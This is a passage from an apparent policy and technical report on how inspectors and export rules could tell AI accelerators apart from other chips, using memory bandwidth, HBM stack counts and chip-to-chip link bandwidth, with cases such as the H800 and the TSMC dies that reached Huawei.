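The narrow link is also harder to interpret. A wide HBM interface is useful only for HBM, while a standard link between dies can lead to memory, another compute die or an input/output chiplet. An inspector who found a standard link would know that the die exchanges a lot of data with a neighbour, but not what the neighbour is. TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* reports that memory makers are still sampling HBM4E, that a launch is expected in 2027, and that Amazon has not named a chip that will use NVHBM. The wide pattern should therefore remain common for at least another product generation.

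Some researchers propose removing the edge interface to memory. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026) describes a proposed device made of sixteen chiplets, each with 24 gigabytes of HBM4 stacked on a logic die. The logic die does the arithmetic and measures about 195 mm². An inspector would see an ordinary-sized die whose memory connections run up into the stack.

### Why language models need bandwidth

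Because a chip must read a network's weights again for every word fragment, or token, memory speed limits how fast it can write. If the weights take up *W* bytes and the memory delivers *B* bytes per second, one user gets at most *B*/*W* tokens per second. For 70 gigabytes of weights on an H100, which reads 3.35 terabytes per second, the limit is

3,350 / 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second.

Each token needs 140 billion operations. With one byte per weight, the H100's tensor cores can do these in 0.07 milliseconds at full speed, but reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds, so the tensor cores are idle more than 99% of the time.

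Several users can share each read of the weights, but the chip must also read each user's stored text. With *n* users and *K* bytes of stored text each, the total output is at most *nB*/(*W* + *nK*) tokens per second. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room beside the weights for ten users with one gigabyte each. Together they get at most 419 tokens per second, or 42 each. Wu and colleagues note that AI agents working through long tasks can need more than 50 gigabytes of stored text, which would not fit beside the weights.

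Two common techniques raise the single-user limit. A mixture-of-experts network uses only some of its weights for each token, and only those active weights count towards *W*. If a tenth are active, one user can get ten times as many tokens. The advantage shrinks with many users, because their tokens need different weights and the chip has to read most of the weights. Operators can also have a small network predict several tokens ahead and the large one check them all in a single read of its weights.

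When the chip processes a prompt, it has the whole text from the start, so it can use each weight it loads for thousands of tokens. A prompt of 10,000 tokens needs 1.4 quadrillion operations on the same network. That takes an H100 at least 0.7 seconds, 34 times as long as loading the weights once. Arithmetic speed therefore matters most when processing prompts, while memory speed matters most when writing answers.

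### Memory in the American export rules

The United States first restricted HBM as a separate product in December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) controls memory with a bandwidth density (the bandwidth of the stack or package divided by its area) above 2 gigabytes per second per mm². The Bureau said every HBM stack then in production exceeded this limit.

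An HBM3E stack delivers about 1,000 gigabytes per second (GB/s) from roughly 120 mm², a density above 8 GB/s per mm². A chip of GDDR7, the memory on current graphics cards, delivers 128 GB/s from about 170 mm², a density of 0.75 GB/s per mm². The threshold falls in the wide gap between the two. The Bureau chose density rather than bandwidth so that a chipmaker could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks.

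The control covers memory that departs from the JEDEC standard, as well as HBM fixed to a logic die that serves as its control interface. Moving the memory controller into the stack, as NVHBM does, would not by itself exempt the stack. A package whose main function is processing is instead subject to the TPP and performance density limits, so a stack with an accelerator in its base die might have to meet those limits.

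Four months later the government restricted a finished accelerator because of its bandwidth. NVIDIA (2025) disclosed that it learned on 9 April that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments. The H20 computes slowly enough to stay outside the TPP limits, but its memory delivers 4 terabytes per second, 19% more than the H100's, so it can generate text for a single user faster. *The H20 Problem*, published by the think tank IFP shortly before the disclosure, had called for stronger controls on chips that run trained networks.

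According to an NVIDIA statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*, the licence requirement also covers any chip that matches the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of them. The statement doesn't include numerical thresholds. The known thresholds come from a Financial Times report on what Intel told its Chinese customers. According to The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*, a chip needs a licence if its memory bandwidth reaches 1,400 gigabytes per second, its input/output bandwidth reaches 1,100, or the two together reach 1,700.

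NVIDIA then planned to switch from HBM to slower GDDR7 memory in a product for China, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Why nobody is buying Nvidia 6000D in China* gives the bandwidth of the RTX 6000D that followed as 1,398 gigabytes per second, just under the reported limit, while Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* gives 1,570, which is above it.

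The bandwidth figures could differ because they assume different speeds for the data wires. Club386 found 28 memory chips connected by 448 data wires. Those wires would carry a total of 1,568 gigabytes per second at 28 gigabits per second each, or 1,400 at 25. An inspector can count the memory chips on a board but can't tell from the count how fast the maker has set them to run, so only a test of the working card would settle which figure is right.

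The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on exports to China sets a ceiling of 6,500 gigabytes per second on total memory bandwidth. The total includes all memory chips connected to the processor, whether HBM in the same package or GDDR on the circuit board. It also includes memory that the processor reaches through a link to another device, unless the exporter has already counted that memory in the link bandwidth. Replacing HBM with another type of memory lowers the total only if the new memory has less bandwidth.

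The next table compares current and recent chips. The bandwidth figures for the H200 and the MI325X come from Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*, and the figure for Blackwell Ultra comes from TweakTown's *NVIDIA details Blackwell Ultra GB300*. The last column gives the limit for one user and 70 gigabytes of weights.

| Chip | External memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Tokens per second, at most |
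|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA RTX 6000D | GDDR7 | 1,398 or 1,570 | 20 or 22 |
| NVIDIA H100 | HBM3 | 3,350 | 48 |
| NVIDIA H20 | HBM3 | 4,000 | 57 |
| NVIDIA H200 | HBM3E | 4,800 | 69 |
| AMD MI325X | HBM3E | 6,000 | 86 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra | HBM3E | 8,000 | 114 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | HBM4 | 22,000 | 314 |

The limit reported in 2025 corresponds to 20 tokens per second, and the 2026 ceiling corresponds to 93. The 2026 ceiling separates Blackwell Ultra and Rubin from the chips that the United States may now license.

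### Accelerators without HBM

The Bureau wrote in 2024 that almost all advanced chips for AI data centres contained HBM. Since then, several companies have announced accelerators with cheaper memory. One is Rubin CPX, which NVIDIA presented in September 2025 as a companion to its main Rubin GPU. Lockwood writes in *Rubin CPX* that the chip has 128 gigabytes of GDDR7 because it was meant to read prompts, which depends more on arithmetic than on memory.

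NVIDIA seems to have changed its mind about Rubin CPX, the best-known accelerator designed without HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) reported that the chip was missing from the company's plans in March. ServeTheHome reports that when journalists asked about it, NVIDIA's representatives said the company was concentrating on Groq's chips. Schilling's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* later reported that Rubin CPX is due in early 2027 after all, with HBM4 instead of GDDR7.

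Intel and Qualcomm chose LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones and laptops, for the accelerators they announced in October 2025 for running trained networks. Intel's Crescent Island has 160 gigabytes, and Intel planned to send samples to customers in the second half of 2026. Qualcomm's AI200 has 768 gigabytes per card, and Qualcomm planned to sell it in 2026.

NVIDIA already sells the RTX Pro 6000, a relative of its gaming cards, for servers. Club386 lists it with 96 gigabytes of GDDR7 and a bandwidth of 1,790 gigabytes per second, about half that of an H100. An inspector who looked only for HBM interfaces would miss these products and the SRAM-based accelerators.

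### Other chips with HBM

Fewer chips cause the opposite error, in which a chip has HBM but is not an AI accelerator. CSET's *A Growing Yard* points out that server processors rarely contain HBM, so a foundry warning based on HBM works poorly for them. The exceptions are mainly for scientific computing. Intel's Xeon Max has four stacks, one for each of its four dies, and Fujitsu's A64FX, which powers the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, has four around a single die. Broadcom's Jericho chips for internet routers use HBM to hold packets waiting for a busy link. AMD also sold gaming cards with HBM between 2015 and 2019.

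Some FPGAs also have HBM. *EdgeALM* (2026) runs an audio language model on one such card, AMD's Alveo U50. The card has two HBM stacks with a nominal bandwidth of 201 gigabytes per second, a seventeenth of the H100's. *EdgeALM* cites another project that reached only about 70 gigabytes per second because of power limits.

Requiring at least three interfaces per die would exclude the U50 and the Xeon Max but keep the H100 and Rubin. It would still wrongly flag the A64FX, and it would miss accelerators made of smaller dies with one or two interfaces each. Even without a minimum, the sign would wrongly flag relatively few wafers, because makers produce far fewer of these lookalikes than gaming GPUs.

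### What a maker loses by hiding the interface or using ordinary memory

A chipmaker can keep memory interfaces off the compute die by putting them on another die. AMD does this in the MI300X, where the HBM connects to the four base dies and the compute chiplets above them have no HBM interface. TSMC makes the base dies on an older process. The disguise loss is therefore close to zero, and an inspector has to examine the wafers of every logic die that goes into the package.

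Giving up HBM reduces bandwidth much more. The table compares HBM with LPDDR, using figures from Wu and colleagues. The last column shows the bandwidth of a die with memory along two 33 mm edges, counting only the whole stacks or packages that fit on each edge.

| Memory | GB/s each | Die edge each (mm) | Number to match one HBM3E stack | Die edge for that number (mm) | GB/s from two edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
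| HBM4 stack | 2,000 | 15 | 1 | 15 | 8,000 |
| HBM3E stack | 1,000 | 11 | 1 | 11 | 6,000 |
| LPDDR6 package | 172.8 | 4.5 | 6 | 27 | 2,419 |
| LPDDR5X package | 76.8 | 4.1 | 14 | 57 | 1,229 |

The die edge that GDDR7 needs is harder to estimate. Eight chips at 128 gigabytes per second each would match an HBM3E stack, and they would need 88 mm of edge at the 11 mm per chip that Wu and colleagues assume. That figure must be too high, because the RTX 5090's die has a perimeter of about 110 mm and connects to sixteen GDDR7 chips, so each takes up less than 7 mm. Eight chips would then need at most 55 mm. The RTX 5090 gets about 1,790 gigabytes per second from its sixteen chips, which is a better guide to what one large die can achieve.

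Disguising an AI accelerator by replacing its HBM with another type of memory slows text generation for a single user the most, because the speed of that task is proportional to memory bandwidth. Compared with a die surrounded by HBM4, the disguised chip would lose about 70% of its speed on this task with LPDDR6, 78% with GDDR7 and 85% with LPDDR5X.

Ordinary memory can partly make up for its lower bandwidth by holding more data. *Trillion-Parameter MoE in a Box* (2026) lists eight LPDDR modules that together supply 1.09 terabytes per second, about as much as one HBM3E stack, and hold 512 gigabytes, 21 times as much as the stack. With more memory, a chip can serve more users each time it reads the weights. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes and each user's stored text takes up one gigabyte, the four HBM4 stacks in the table have room for 74 users and allow at most 4,110 tokens per second.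 The fourteen LPDDR6 packages have room for 154 users and allow at most 1,660. Total output is 60% lower with LPDDR6, but the speed for each user falls further, from 56 tokens per second to 11.

Wu and colleagues also found that larger, slower memory suited text generation. Their best design produced 2.72 times as many tokens per joule as an H100. That figure measures energy efficiency, but a state with a limited number of hidden wafers would care more about output per die.

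Training would lose less performance. In the idealised matrix multiplication used earlier to test smaller caches, an H100 with its full cache needed only 0.56 terabytes per second to keep its arrays busy, which even LPDDR5X could supply. Real training also includes steps that read a lot of data and do little arithmetic with it. If these steps take 15% of the time on an H100, switching to memory at 1,229 gigabytes per second would make training take 26% longer, a disguise loss of about 21%. With LPDDR6 the loss would be about 5%. Reading prompts would lose the least performance, because the 10,000-token prompt would still need 0.7 seconds of arithmetic, while LPDDR5X would deliver the weights in 0.06 seconds.

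A state that mainly wants to train networks would therefore lose little by giving up HBM, while one that wants to run them for many users would lose much more. Removing matrix-multiply arrays had the opposite result, hurting training most. A chip with neither feature would perform badly at both tasks.

An accelerator that uses ordinary memory, such as GDDR7 or LPDDR, would have long rows of smaller interfaces around the edges of its die. The inspector might mistake it for a gaming GPU, but not for a small phone processor.

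### Counting HBM stacks as a second check

Inspectors can get evidence from the HBM supply without recognising the logic die. The treaty notes from If Anyone Builds It recommend monitoring HBM production, partly because two or three companies dominate it. If those companies report how many stacks they deliver and to whom, inspectors can compare the total with the number of accelerators chipmakers declare.

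Suppose memory makers deliver 10 million stacks in a year and chipmakers declare 1.2 million accelerators with eight stacks each. Those accelerators use 9.6 million stacks, leaving 400,000, enough for 50,000 undeclared accelerators. The remaining stacks might also be in inventory, broken or used in other products. A chipmaker that had disguised the logic die would still have to explain the missing memory or persuade the memory maker to falsify its records.

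One US rule already requires a similar count. The December 2024 controls let companies from the United States and allied countries send some older HBM, with a density below 3.3, to packaging plants in China without a licence. A plant not owned by a company from one of these countries must return the finished packages to the exporter, which checks that they contain as many stacks as it sent. A difference of more than 1% is a warning sign that the exporter must resolve, or report to the Bureau within 60 days.

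The same tolerance would be too loose for a worldwide count. One per cent of 10 million stacks is 100,000, enough for 12,500 accelerators with eight stacks each. That is more than twice the 5,000-chip cluster that Scher and Thiergart thought a state could hide in an ordinary-looking building. Inspectors would need serial numbers or separate accounts for smaller groups of stacks to reduce the number that could go missing unnoticed.

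Memory supply already constrains accelerator makers. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) reports that a worsening HBM shortage led NVIDIA to test versions of its next GPU with much less memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* puts the smallest at 192 gigabytes, a third less than the current Rubin has. A shortage makes unexplained HBM stacks easier to notice, since legitimate buyers want every one. But it also encourages makers to use fewer stacks per accelerator, so inspectors can't assume that number is fixed.

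Outsiders have already drawn conclusions from memory orders. PC Gamer's *It looks like Nvidia's AI inference GPU won't see the light of day* relays a Korean report that treated Rubin CPX as effectively cancelled because nobody had seen orders for its circuit boards or GDDR7. Inspectors can also identify the memory's maker from a finished product. According to Semiconductor Digest, the analysis firm TechInsights opened a Blackwell package and identified SK Hynix as the maker of its eight HBM stacks.

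The check is weaker where one organisation controls both the memory and the logic chip. Samsung makes HBM and also runs a foundry for logic chips. A state with its own memory industry could supply its hidden accelerators from undeclared production. The Bureau said in 2024 that Chinese accelerators relied on imported HBM, but the Chinese memory maker CXMT has been developing its own HBM. HBM4 makes checking somewhat easier because memory makers now use a logic process for the base die, as *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) explains. Each stack needs one base die, so inspectors at logic fabs could count those too.

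Counting packages would work much less well for ordinary memory such as LPDDR. A million accelerators with fourteen LPDDR packages each would use 14 million packages. Phone makers sell more than a billion phones a year, nearly all with at least one LPDDR package, so an unexplained 1.5% of the packages sold for phones would be enough to supply the accelerators.

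## Measuring the links between chips

On a typical accelerator, the memory interfaces take up two edges of the die, and the links to other chips use the remaining edges. A gaming GPU has tensor cores and fast memory but few links, so the number of links can help distinguish it from an accelerator where the earlier features could not.

### What accelerators exchange during training

The simplest way to train a network on many accelerators is to give each one a full copy of the weights and a different portion of the text. At each step, every accelerator uses its text to compute a gradient for each weight, a number that indicates how to change that weight to reduce the network's errors. The accelerators then average their gradients so that every copy changes in the same way.

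Suppose the network has 10 billion weights and each gradient takes up two bytes, or 20 gigabytes in all. In a common method, the accelerators form a ring and pass pieces of the list around it twice, first to add up the totals and then to distribute them. With *N* accelerators in the ring, each one sends

2 × (*N* − 1)/*N* × 20 GB,

or almost 40 GB if *N* is large. An H100 can send 450 GB/s over NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs, so the exchange takes 0.09 seconds. A network card that carries 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s, needs 0.8 seconds.

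Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. If each accelerator handles 10,000 tokens per step, it performs 600 trillion operations, which take 1.5 seconds at a realistic 400 trillion per second. The exchange therefore adds 6% to the step's duration over NVLink and 53% over the network card. Accelerators can avoid some of this delay by sending the gradients for some layers while they compute the others.

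When a network is too large for one accelerator, several can share each matrix multiplication, a technique called tensor parallelism. They then have to combine partial results several times in every layer, and the next multiplication usually has to wait until they finish. For example, a network with 70 billion weights might have 80 layers and represent each token as 8,192 two-byte numbers. If eight accelerators process 10,000 tokens together and combine results four times per layer, each one sends about 92 GB per step.

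The table gives the time for both kinds of exchange. PCIe is the standard connection between a processor and its add-in cards.

| Link | GB/s in each direction | Averaging gradients (seconds) | Sharing every layer (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, NVLink | 450 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| H800, a version of the H100 for China | 200 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| PCIe 5.0, 16 lanes | 64 | 0.63 | 1.43 |
| 400-gigabit network card | 50 | 0.80 | 1.84 |
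| *Computing time, for comparison* | | *1.5* | *1.3* |

### Counting lanes

SerDes is short for serialiser/deserialiser. The sending circuit gathers bits from many slow wires on the die into one fast stream, and the receiving circuit spreads them out again. A transmitter and a receiver together form a lane. Designers place copies of the same lane circuit in a row along the edge of the die, where an inspector can count them with an infrared microscope. The inspector can check that count against the contacts on the surface. Each signal travels over a pair of wires, so its contacts also come in pairs, usually with grounded contacts around them to block interference.

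The total bandwidth is the number of lanes multiplied by the speed of each. The H100 has 18 NVLink connections with two lanes each. At 100 gigabits per second each, the 36 lanes carry 3,600 gigabits, or 450 GB, per second in each direction. NVIDIA advertises the sum of both directions, 900 GB/s.

Counting lanes doesn't reveal their speed. NVIDIA's B200 also has 18 connections with two lanes each, but runs them twice as fast, for a total of 1,800 GB/s. Broadcom offers its Tomahawk 6 switch chip with either 512 lanes at 200 gigabits per second or 1,024 lanes at 100. An inspector who doesn't know which generation of SerDes a die uses could easily misjudge its bandwidth by a factor of two.

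The inspector also has to leave out links that stay inside the package, because they don't help the GPU join a cluster. The two dies of a Blackwell GPU exchange 10 terabytes per second, more than five times the B200's NVLink bandwidth. These links use thousands of short wires and look more like an HBM interface than a row of SerDes. Designers could not easily use SerDes instead, because signals that leave the package need much more energy. Broadcom's *High Performance Ethernet* (2025) says the older Tomahawk 5 uses under 1 watt per 100 gigabits per second, or at most 10 picojoules per bit, including the energy used to direct the data. Even at half that energy per bit, Blackwell's internal link would use 400 watts.

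### Switches have more links than accelerators

A switch chip receives data on one lane and sends it out on another, so it needs as many lanes as possible. Broadcom (2026) announced in March that it was shipping the Tomahawk 6 in volume. The chip carries 102.4 terabits per second, and ServeTheHome's *Broadcom Tomahawk 6 Launched for 1.6TbE Generation* explains that this is enough to give each of 512 accelerators a 200-gigabit link. Broadcom counts data in only one direction. NVIDIA counts both, and by that method the total is 25,600 GB/s, 28 times the H100's.

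The next table compares the link bandwidth of the Tomahawk 6, accelerators and other chips, adding both directions together. For accelerators, it includes only the links meant for other accelerators, and for the Intel and gaming chips, it includes their PCIe lanes. The last column divides arithmetic speed, measured as TPP, by link bandwidth. Ironwood is the TPU that Google introduced in 2025, and the Ascend 950PR is Huawei's accelerator for 2026.

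| Chip | Link bandwidth (GB/s) | TPP | TPP per GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom Tomahawk 6 (switch) | 25,600 | near 0 | near 0 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (accelerator) | 3,600 | 140,000 | 39 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR (accelerator) | 2,000 | 8,000 | 4 |
| NVIDIA B200 (accelerator) | 1,800 | 36,000 | 20 |
| Google Ironwood (accelerator) | 1,200 | 36,900 | 31 |
| NVIDIA H100 (accelerator) | 900 | 15,800 | 18 |
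| NVIDIA H20 (accelerator for China) | 900 | 2,370 | 2.6 |
| Intel Emerald Rapids (server processor) | 640 | 2,600 | 4 |
| NVIDIA H800 (accelerator for China) | 400 | 15,800 | 40 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 (gaming GPU) | 128 | 6,700 | 52 |

An inspector who looked for the chip with the most link bandwidth would pick the switch rather than an accelerator. Any bandwidth threshold low enough to include the H100 would also include AMD's EPYC server processors, whose 128 PCIe lanes carry about 1,000 GB/s.

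The ratio of arithmetic to link bandwidth is much higher for accelerators than for switches. Some switch chips do a little arithmetic, such as adding up gradients as they pass through, but the ratio for NVIDIA's NVLink switch is below 0.01. A minimum of 1 would exclude the switches and keep every accelerator in the table. It would also keep the server processor, which has the same ratio as Huawei's accelerator and a higher one than the H20.

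For gaming GPUs, the bandwidth itself is a more useful measure than the ratio. The RTX 5090 has sixteen PCIe lanes and no NVLink, which gives it a third of the H800's bandwidth and a seventh of the H100's. NVIDIA dropped NVLink from its gaming cards with the RTX 40 series in 2022. Phone processors have only a few lanes, for storage, a modem and a USB port.

This test finds only accelerators designed to work in large groups. The RTX Pro 6000 server card uses the same die as the RTX 5090 and connects only through PCIe. An inspector looking for many fast links would miss it, along with other accelerators that companies run alone or in small groups.

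### The 600 GB/s threshold

The United States tried to use link bandwidth to identify AI accelerators, but dropped the test after a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its arithmetic speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, had to reach 4,800, and its links had to carry at least 600 GB/s in both directions combined. The link total excluded connections to volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, so bandwidth to HBM did not count.

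NVIDIA's A100, then its main accelerator, was just over the first threshold at 4,992 and exactly on the second. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls by the American think tank CSIS, officials assumed that AI capability came from the power of each chip and the ability to connect many of them. A chip with slow links would be hard to use in a large cluster.

NVIDIA responded with the A800, which has the A100's arithmetic speed but only 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. It later made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. CSIS lists the H800's bandwidth as 300 GB/s, but DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that used thousands of H800s, gives it as 400 GB/s. Even with 128 GB/s of PCIe bandwidth added, the H800 stays under the limit.

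*DeepSeek*, Allen's (2025) testimony to a congressional committee, describes how NVIDIA did this so quickly. Officials had expected that a chip meeting one threshold but not the other would take years to develop. But NVIDIA already designed its chips so that it could switch off defective parts after manufacture, and it made the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100s. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* reports that production began in the third quarter of 2022.

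The rule was meant to prevent reversible limits by covering chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted bandwidth. NVIDIA said nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. However, the Bureau determined a chip's bandwidth from the highest figure in the maker's manual or brochure, not by examining the chip. CSIS points out that a maker could understate the figure or sell chips with adjustable links.

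By December 2022, former officials told Allen, the administration knew that sales of the two chips were defeating its policy. It took until October 2023 to change the rule, and NVIDIA's disclosed sales to China over roughly that year exceeded $9 billion. Some of those sales were of other products. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), a press release, officials announced that they had removed "interconnect bandwidth" as a criterion. (The rule itself is muddled on this point. In its reply to one comment, the Bureau wrote that it was keeping the transfer-rate test, but the new criteria contain no such test.)

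A company had also asked the Bureau of Industry and Security how to classify a router or switch component that met the 2022 thresholds. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau replied that it had never meant the controls to cover telecommunications equipment. It could exclude switches by their purpose because exporters have to declare what they are selling. An inspector with an unlabelled wafer would need a physical test, such as the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth.

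NVIDIA adapted to the new rule by doing the reverse with the H20, which keeps the H100's 900 GB/s of NVLink but has much less arithmetic speed. The H800 and H20 use the same die design, but the ratio of arithmetic to link bandwidth is 40 for the H800 and 2.6 for the H20. A finished product's ratio can therefore reflect the rule its maker was avoiding more than it reflects the die. The 2025 licence requirement for the H20 made link bandwidth a consideration again, and Tom's Hardware reports that the government restricted AMD's MI308 as well.

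### Training DeepSeek-V3 on slower links

DeepSeek trained its V3 language model on 2,048 H800s. V3 is a mixture-of-experts network with 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) describes how the company designed the network and its training around the H800's slower links.

DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training because it was inefficient over the reduced NVLink. It instead used pipeline parallelism, in which each group of GPUs holds some of the layers and passes only its finished output to the next group. It also arranged the work so the GPUs could send data while computing. Each server had eight GPUs and eight 400-gigabit network cards.

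The most unusual change was to the model itself. In a layer, V3 sends each token to eight of 256 specialised blocks, called experts. If those experts were on eight different servers, the GPU would have to send eight copies over the slow network between servers. DeepSeek put the experts in eight groups, one per server, and limited each token to four groups. A GPU then sends at most four copies between servers, and NVLink distributes them within each server. Sending these copies as 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers halved the data again.

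Managing this traffic occupied up to 20 of the processor blocks on each H800, about 15% of the total. An H100 would probably need some of its blocks for the same job, since its network cards are no faster.

The amount of computing that DeepSeek got from each chip gives a rough idea of how much the slower links held back training. Training V3 took about 250 billion operations for each of 14.8 trillion tokens, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations in total. Allen reports that DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU-hours, so each H800 averaged about 370 trillion operations per second, or 37% of its 16-bit peak. Meta reported 38–43% for its largest Llama 3.1 model, trained on up to 16,000 H100s. The comparison makes the H800 look better than it should, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. But the links clearly did not leave the chips idle most of the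 time.

Some reports claim that DeepSeek also had H100s, and Allen notes that it would have had a reason to hide them. But he finds it credible that V3 could be trained entirely on H800s, because so many of its design choices suit a chip with limited link bandwidth. The number of chips DeepSeek could get may have limited it more than link bandwidth did. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but that policy and regulatory constraints kept them to just over 2,000.

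### What a maker loses by hiding or slowing the links

Links that are switched off for sale are still visible on the wafer. An inspector who counted the lanes on an A800 die would find all of the A100's lanes. A bandwidth test on the packaged chip would detect only the working links, so a maker that could switch the others back on later would lose no bandwidth permanently. Blown fuses make the links harder to switch back on, though the same doubts apply as for disabled arrays.

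Moving the links to a separate die hides them better. AMD's MI300X already has its external links on the base dies under the compute chiplets. Zhao and colleagues recommend going further and building the network card into an input/output die in the same package, to reduce delays. The compute die would then have only a dense interface to the input/output die. At half a picojoule per bit, carrying 1,800 GB/s between the two dies would take about 7 watts, less than 1% of a B200's power, so the disguise loss is close to zero.

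The input/output die would still contain many SerDes, but it could be mistaken for part of a switch. IBS Electronics' *Broadcom's 102.4 Tbps Tomahawk 6 Redefines AI Data Center Networking* (2025) describes the Tomahawk 6 switch as the first in its line made from chiplets.

A maker could also replace its own type of link with a standard one such as Ethernet. It would lose little bandwidth, since Ethernet lanes now run at 200 gigabits per second, as fast as the B200's NVLink lanes. Broadcom already sells the Tomahawk 6 for connecting accelerators directly to one another over Ethernet. The maker could then call the links by a different name, but the inspector would count just as many lanes.

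Sixteen PCIe lanes would look much less suspicious, because a gaming GPU has the same number. In the earlier example, sharing every layer over PCIe would lengthen a training step from 1.5 to 2.7 seconds, a disguise loss of 45%. If each accelerator held a full copy of the network and only averaged gradients with the others, the loss would be 25%, or less if it sent gradients while computing. Pipeline parallelism would also reduce the loss for large networks. With the H800's links, the loss would be only 14% even if the accelerators shared every layer.

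Slow links can do more harm when a mixture-of-experts network generates text, because each token must travel to its experts and back in every layer. Zhao and colleagues estimate that V3 could generate at most 67 tokens per second per user over 50 GB/s links, and about 1,200 over the 900 GB/s links in NVIDIA's Blackwell racks. Both figures are theoretical limits that leave out most other delays. The slower system could still serve many users at once. The estimate assumes that each chip handles two batches of 32 tokens, so the combined limit per chip is about 4,300 tokens per second.

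Optical links carry data as light through glass fibre, which allows much longer connections than copper. In most data centres, a separate module turns the electrical signal into light, so the chip still needs the same SerDes. Makers have begun to move this conversion into the package. Broadcom offers the Tomahawk 6 with built-in optics, and in 2025 the American company Ayar Labs announced an optical chiplet that carries 8 terabits per second and connects to the neighbouring die through a standard die-to-die interface. An accelerator with such a chiplet would need no long-range SerDes on its compute die. The inspector would have to wait until the chip is packaged, when the fibre connectors are easy to see.

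Training methods that communicate less could remove the need for fast links between distant parts of a cluster. In DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), several groups of accelerators train their own copies of a network and combine the changes only after many steps. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary training, in which the copies synchronise at every step. It derived formulas to predict the results for larger networks, then tested those predictions. DiLoCo reduced total communication by a factor of more than 100 and, as predicted, produced a better network than ordinary training did from the same amount of text.

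If the accelerators in the 10-billion-weight example synchronised every 100 steps, they would exchange 40 GB for every 150 seconds of computing. With a 400-gigabit network card, the exchange would add 0.5% to the training time. Over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection, it would take 32 seconds, or about 18% of the total time. At that speed, the accelerators could be in different buildings.

However, each group must hold a complete copy of the network, and the accelerators within a group must still exchange data at every step. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, including the gradients and other running values. A network with 70 billion weights therefore needs 1.1 terabytes, which takes at least 14 H100s or four Rubin packages to hold. V3 would need at least 135 H100s or 38 Rubin packages. Accelerators with more memory can train the same network in smaller groups, so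 fewer of them depend on fast links.

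## Screening orders at a foundry: the US rule and the dies made for Huawei

US export rules forbid foundries to make powerful AI accelerators for Chinese customers without a licence, so a foundry already has to decide whether a design it receives is for such a chip. In the best-known failure of this screening, TSMC made large numbers of accelerator dies for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and a matching die turned up in a processor sold by Huawei. The United States responded with a rule based on a chip's manufacturing process and number of transistors.

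### How the dies reached Huawei

Huawei released its Ascend 910 accelerator in 2019, and TSMC made the compute die on a 7 nm process. In 2020 the United States barred foundries that use American equipment from making chips for Huawei. When a successor, the Ascend 910B, appeared, many observers assumed that SMIC, China's largest foundry, had made it.

In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and found that TSMC had made the die. Evertiq reports that TSMC informed the US and Taiwanese governments. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, Sophgo had ordered a chip that closely resembled the original Ascend 910, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. Sophgo is affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines.

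The companies dispute how the die got into the 910B. TechSpot, citing two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, reports that Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC. Sophgo denied any links to Huawei. Huawei said it had made no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules, and TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. In January 2025 the US government added Sophgo to its Entity List of foreign organisations that American suppliers may not serve without a licence.

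Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could also face a penalty of $1 billion or more (The Japan Times, 2025). US law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. Sophgo's wafers were worth roughly $500 million by one estimate, so the maximum would be about $1 billion. In August 2026 the penalty was still only a possibility.

Estimates of the number of dies differ. TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe* (2025) relays a figure of nearly 3 million. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China* reports enough silicon for around a million two-die processors, or about 2 million dies.

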